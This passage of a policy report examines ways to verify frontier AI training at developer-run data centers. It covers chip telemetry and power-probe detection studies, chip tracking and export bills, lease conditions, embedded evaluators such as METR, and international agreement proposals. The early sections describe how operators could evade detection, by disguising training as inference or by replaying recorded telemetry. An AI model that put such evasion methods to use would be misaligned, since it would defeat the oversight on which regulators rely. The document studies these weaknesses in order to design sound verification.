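Measuring at the chip gives a clearer signal. Accelerators already report their power use, temperature and activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used these readings to distinguish 93 training jobs from 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs unrelated to machine learning. They disguised 59 of the training jobs. Average accuracy was 98.2%, but it fell to about 43% for the best disguise, which mixed small training updates into ordinary inference.

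An owner-operator could defeat this check without disguising anything, because its own software collects the readings. It could record the readings from a day of genuine inference and send them to the regulator while the chips did something else. Researchers hope to build chips that sign their readings in a way the operator can't forge.

Inspectors could avoid relying on the operator's software by attaching their own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. Five-second recordings let them distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was the model update, which never happens during inference. They also disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. A detector trained on other disguises caught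 three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the hardest one 48% to 88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule based on the dip in power during the update.

Inspectors could probe a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a tenth of the chips at a site declared for inference were secretly training, a random sample of 45 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But if the detector misclassified 3% of actual inference as training, those 45 probes would also produce about one false alarm, so inspectors would have to repeat the measurement before accusing anyone. The method also needs testing on large clusters, since frontier training runs use tens of thousands of chips, while Gargiulo and Kulp used a single chip and models with at most 21 billion parameters.

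### Following chips from the factory

Chip makers know how many accelerators they ship and to whom. Their records are useful for checking an owner-operated site because the developer doesn't write them. Google is a partial exception, since it designs its own TPUs, but Broadcom and TSMC would have records of those too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes starting earlier in the supply chain, by requiring the main companies to register their factories with a central verifier.

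Sales records go out of date when chips move. In a case filed in March 2026, American prosecutors allege that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that about $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that the defendants allegedly used replica servers to fool inspectors. No court has ruled on these claims.

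Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence program collects readings from each server and can show where its chips are. For the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the program. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the program covers more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than half the number at Colossus 1 alone.

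Fleet Intelligence also records how busy each chip is and how well the connections between chips work, which could help identify training. But the customer installs and manages the software, and Nvidia can't use it to shut down a chip, as Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Nvidia's requirement doesn't cover American developers that run their own sites in the United States.

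Congress may soon require some chip tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March. The committee's version did not require tracking hardware or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). A later version would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add that version to the annual defense bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but this one had not yet passed.

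Both bills, like the Remote Access Security Act that the House passed in January, are about exports. A regulator would learn nothing from them about a cluster that an American developer runs in Georgia or Tennessee.

The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access has the same limit and is lenient toward American owner-operators abroad. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but recipients with a US headquarters or parent company may qualify for an exception if they meet reporting requirements. It also exempts chips that run commercial recommender systems, if companies report using the exemption (summarized in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026)). The government would need another way to check that those chips weren't training a frontier model.

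### Landlords and lenders

A landlord can evict a tenant, whereas a chip maker has less control over a customer after a sale. In April 2026, a landlord in Malaysia ended its contract with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company under investigation for suspected chip smuggling, and reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The US government put Megaspeed on its export blacklist in November, seven months after the landlord acted. But by April the investigation had already lasted months, much longer than a 29-day training run.

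An AI law could require landlords and lenders to include a licence condition in their contracts. No deal financing a frontier developer is publicly known to include one. The condition would also lapse when the contract ended. For example, if Anthropic buys the TPUs at the end of its first lease, it will no longer have a lessor to enforce the condition. Nor would the condition cover a developer that paid cash for its site and chips, since it would have no landlord or lender.

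### Inspectors and embedded evaluators

People inside the company can find out things that sensors cannot detect, such as what a training run is for and whether it is the one the developer declared. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the choice raised doubts about Accenture's independence because the two companies already ran a joint business group and Anthropic was paying for the work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

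In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR company computers, office space and access to internal systems. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. A common way to estimate a training run's compute is to multiply the model's size by the amount of training data. Without the architecture, METR might have to rely instead on records of how many chips ran and for how long.

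OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. It can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The evaluators get the internal resources that each project needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that this falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

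These arrangements improve on earlier ones. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. But evaluators still depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI fired three people in October for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

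An evaluator invited by a company can't do the job of a licensing authority. The company chooses the evaluator and decides what it may see. The evaluator can't make a developer hand over records, refuse permission for a training run or fine anyone, and it has no access to developers that haven't invited it. In May, METR (2026) published its view that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR could only publish its criticism, whereas a licensing authority could have withheld approval until Anthropic produced better evidence.

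Small inspection teams are a further problem. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell sells security services, but the comparison is fair. Bank examiners also have legal powers, which Congress could give to AI inspectors.

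### Comparing the checkpoints

The table assumes that one company both develops the model and runs the machines.

| Checkpoint | What it can observe | Can the developer withhold it? | Can it tell training from other use? | Can it stop a run? | Does it work today? | Example or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on the developer | Potentially everything | Yes, at the risk of penalties | Yes, if the reports are honest | Only through a regulator's order | For disclosure, but not for licensing | California's SB 53 |
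| Site register | Location, user and power capacity | Partly; outsiders can spot large sites | No | No | No | Biden order's cluster reports, ended in 2025 |
| Chip makers' and foundries' records | Number and type of chips sold | Not at delivery, but it can move chips later | No | No | Partly | Nvidia's tracking of over 100,000 GPUs |
| Lease and loan conditions | Tenant, payments and sometimes chip numbers | Mostly | No | Yes, but slowly | No known licence conditions | Megaspeed's lost lease in Malaysia |
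| Utility records and satellite images | Buildings and total power | With difficulty, unless it makes its own power | Only a hint | A utility can cut all power | For a site's size, but not its use | Cleanview's study of Abilene |
| Independent power meter | Power use several times a second | It can disguise the signal at a high cost | Usually, in simulations | No | Not yet tested at a real site | Kimpson and colleagues |
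| Checks built into chips | Activity, power and sometimes location | Yes, by forging readings | Usually, but a good disguise can work | Not at present | Partly | Rahman and Tajdari |
| Inspectors and auditors | Records, staff and machines | Yes, unless the law requires access | Yes, with reliable records | Only with legal powers | As voluntary pilots | METR at Anthropic |

A regulator could combine several of these checkpoints, since their weaknesses differ. Chip sales records would show that a developer had 100,000 H100s, and a meter could show that it was training something. An inspector could then ask for the licence and check the run's records against both. To hide the run, the developer would have to evade all three checks for a month. But this only works if the inspector has a legal right to enter and someone has the power to order the run stopped.

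### International proposals

Researchers who design international agreements already assume that governments can't trust the company running the machines, so their proposals treat an owner-operated site much like a cloud data center.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and, at first, give inspectors continuous physical access to them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site.

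These limits are far stricter than the 10^26 threshold in American proposals. The cluster of 100,000 H100s that needs 29 days to reach 10^26 operations would pass 10^24 in seven hours. At the same efficiency, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 and five years to reach 10^24. The cap therefore makes a banned run at any one unmonitored site very slow, though someone could still try to link many small sites.

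In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) focus on how to check that countries comply. One of their six layers of verification uses security features in the chips, and two use external devices to monitor the chips. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues want inspectors both to confirm what a developer says it is doing and to look for compute it hasn't declared, so an owner-operator's own reports would not be enough.

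Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors install their own cameras in data centers to make sure that nobody adds, removes or tampers with chips. The cameras would not show what the chips were computing.

The 2026 proposals in Congress are much vaguer about other countries. The Sanders–Casar bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to stop others from building superintelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Scher and colleagues accept that governments aren't ready to adopt their full plan and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.
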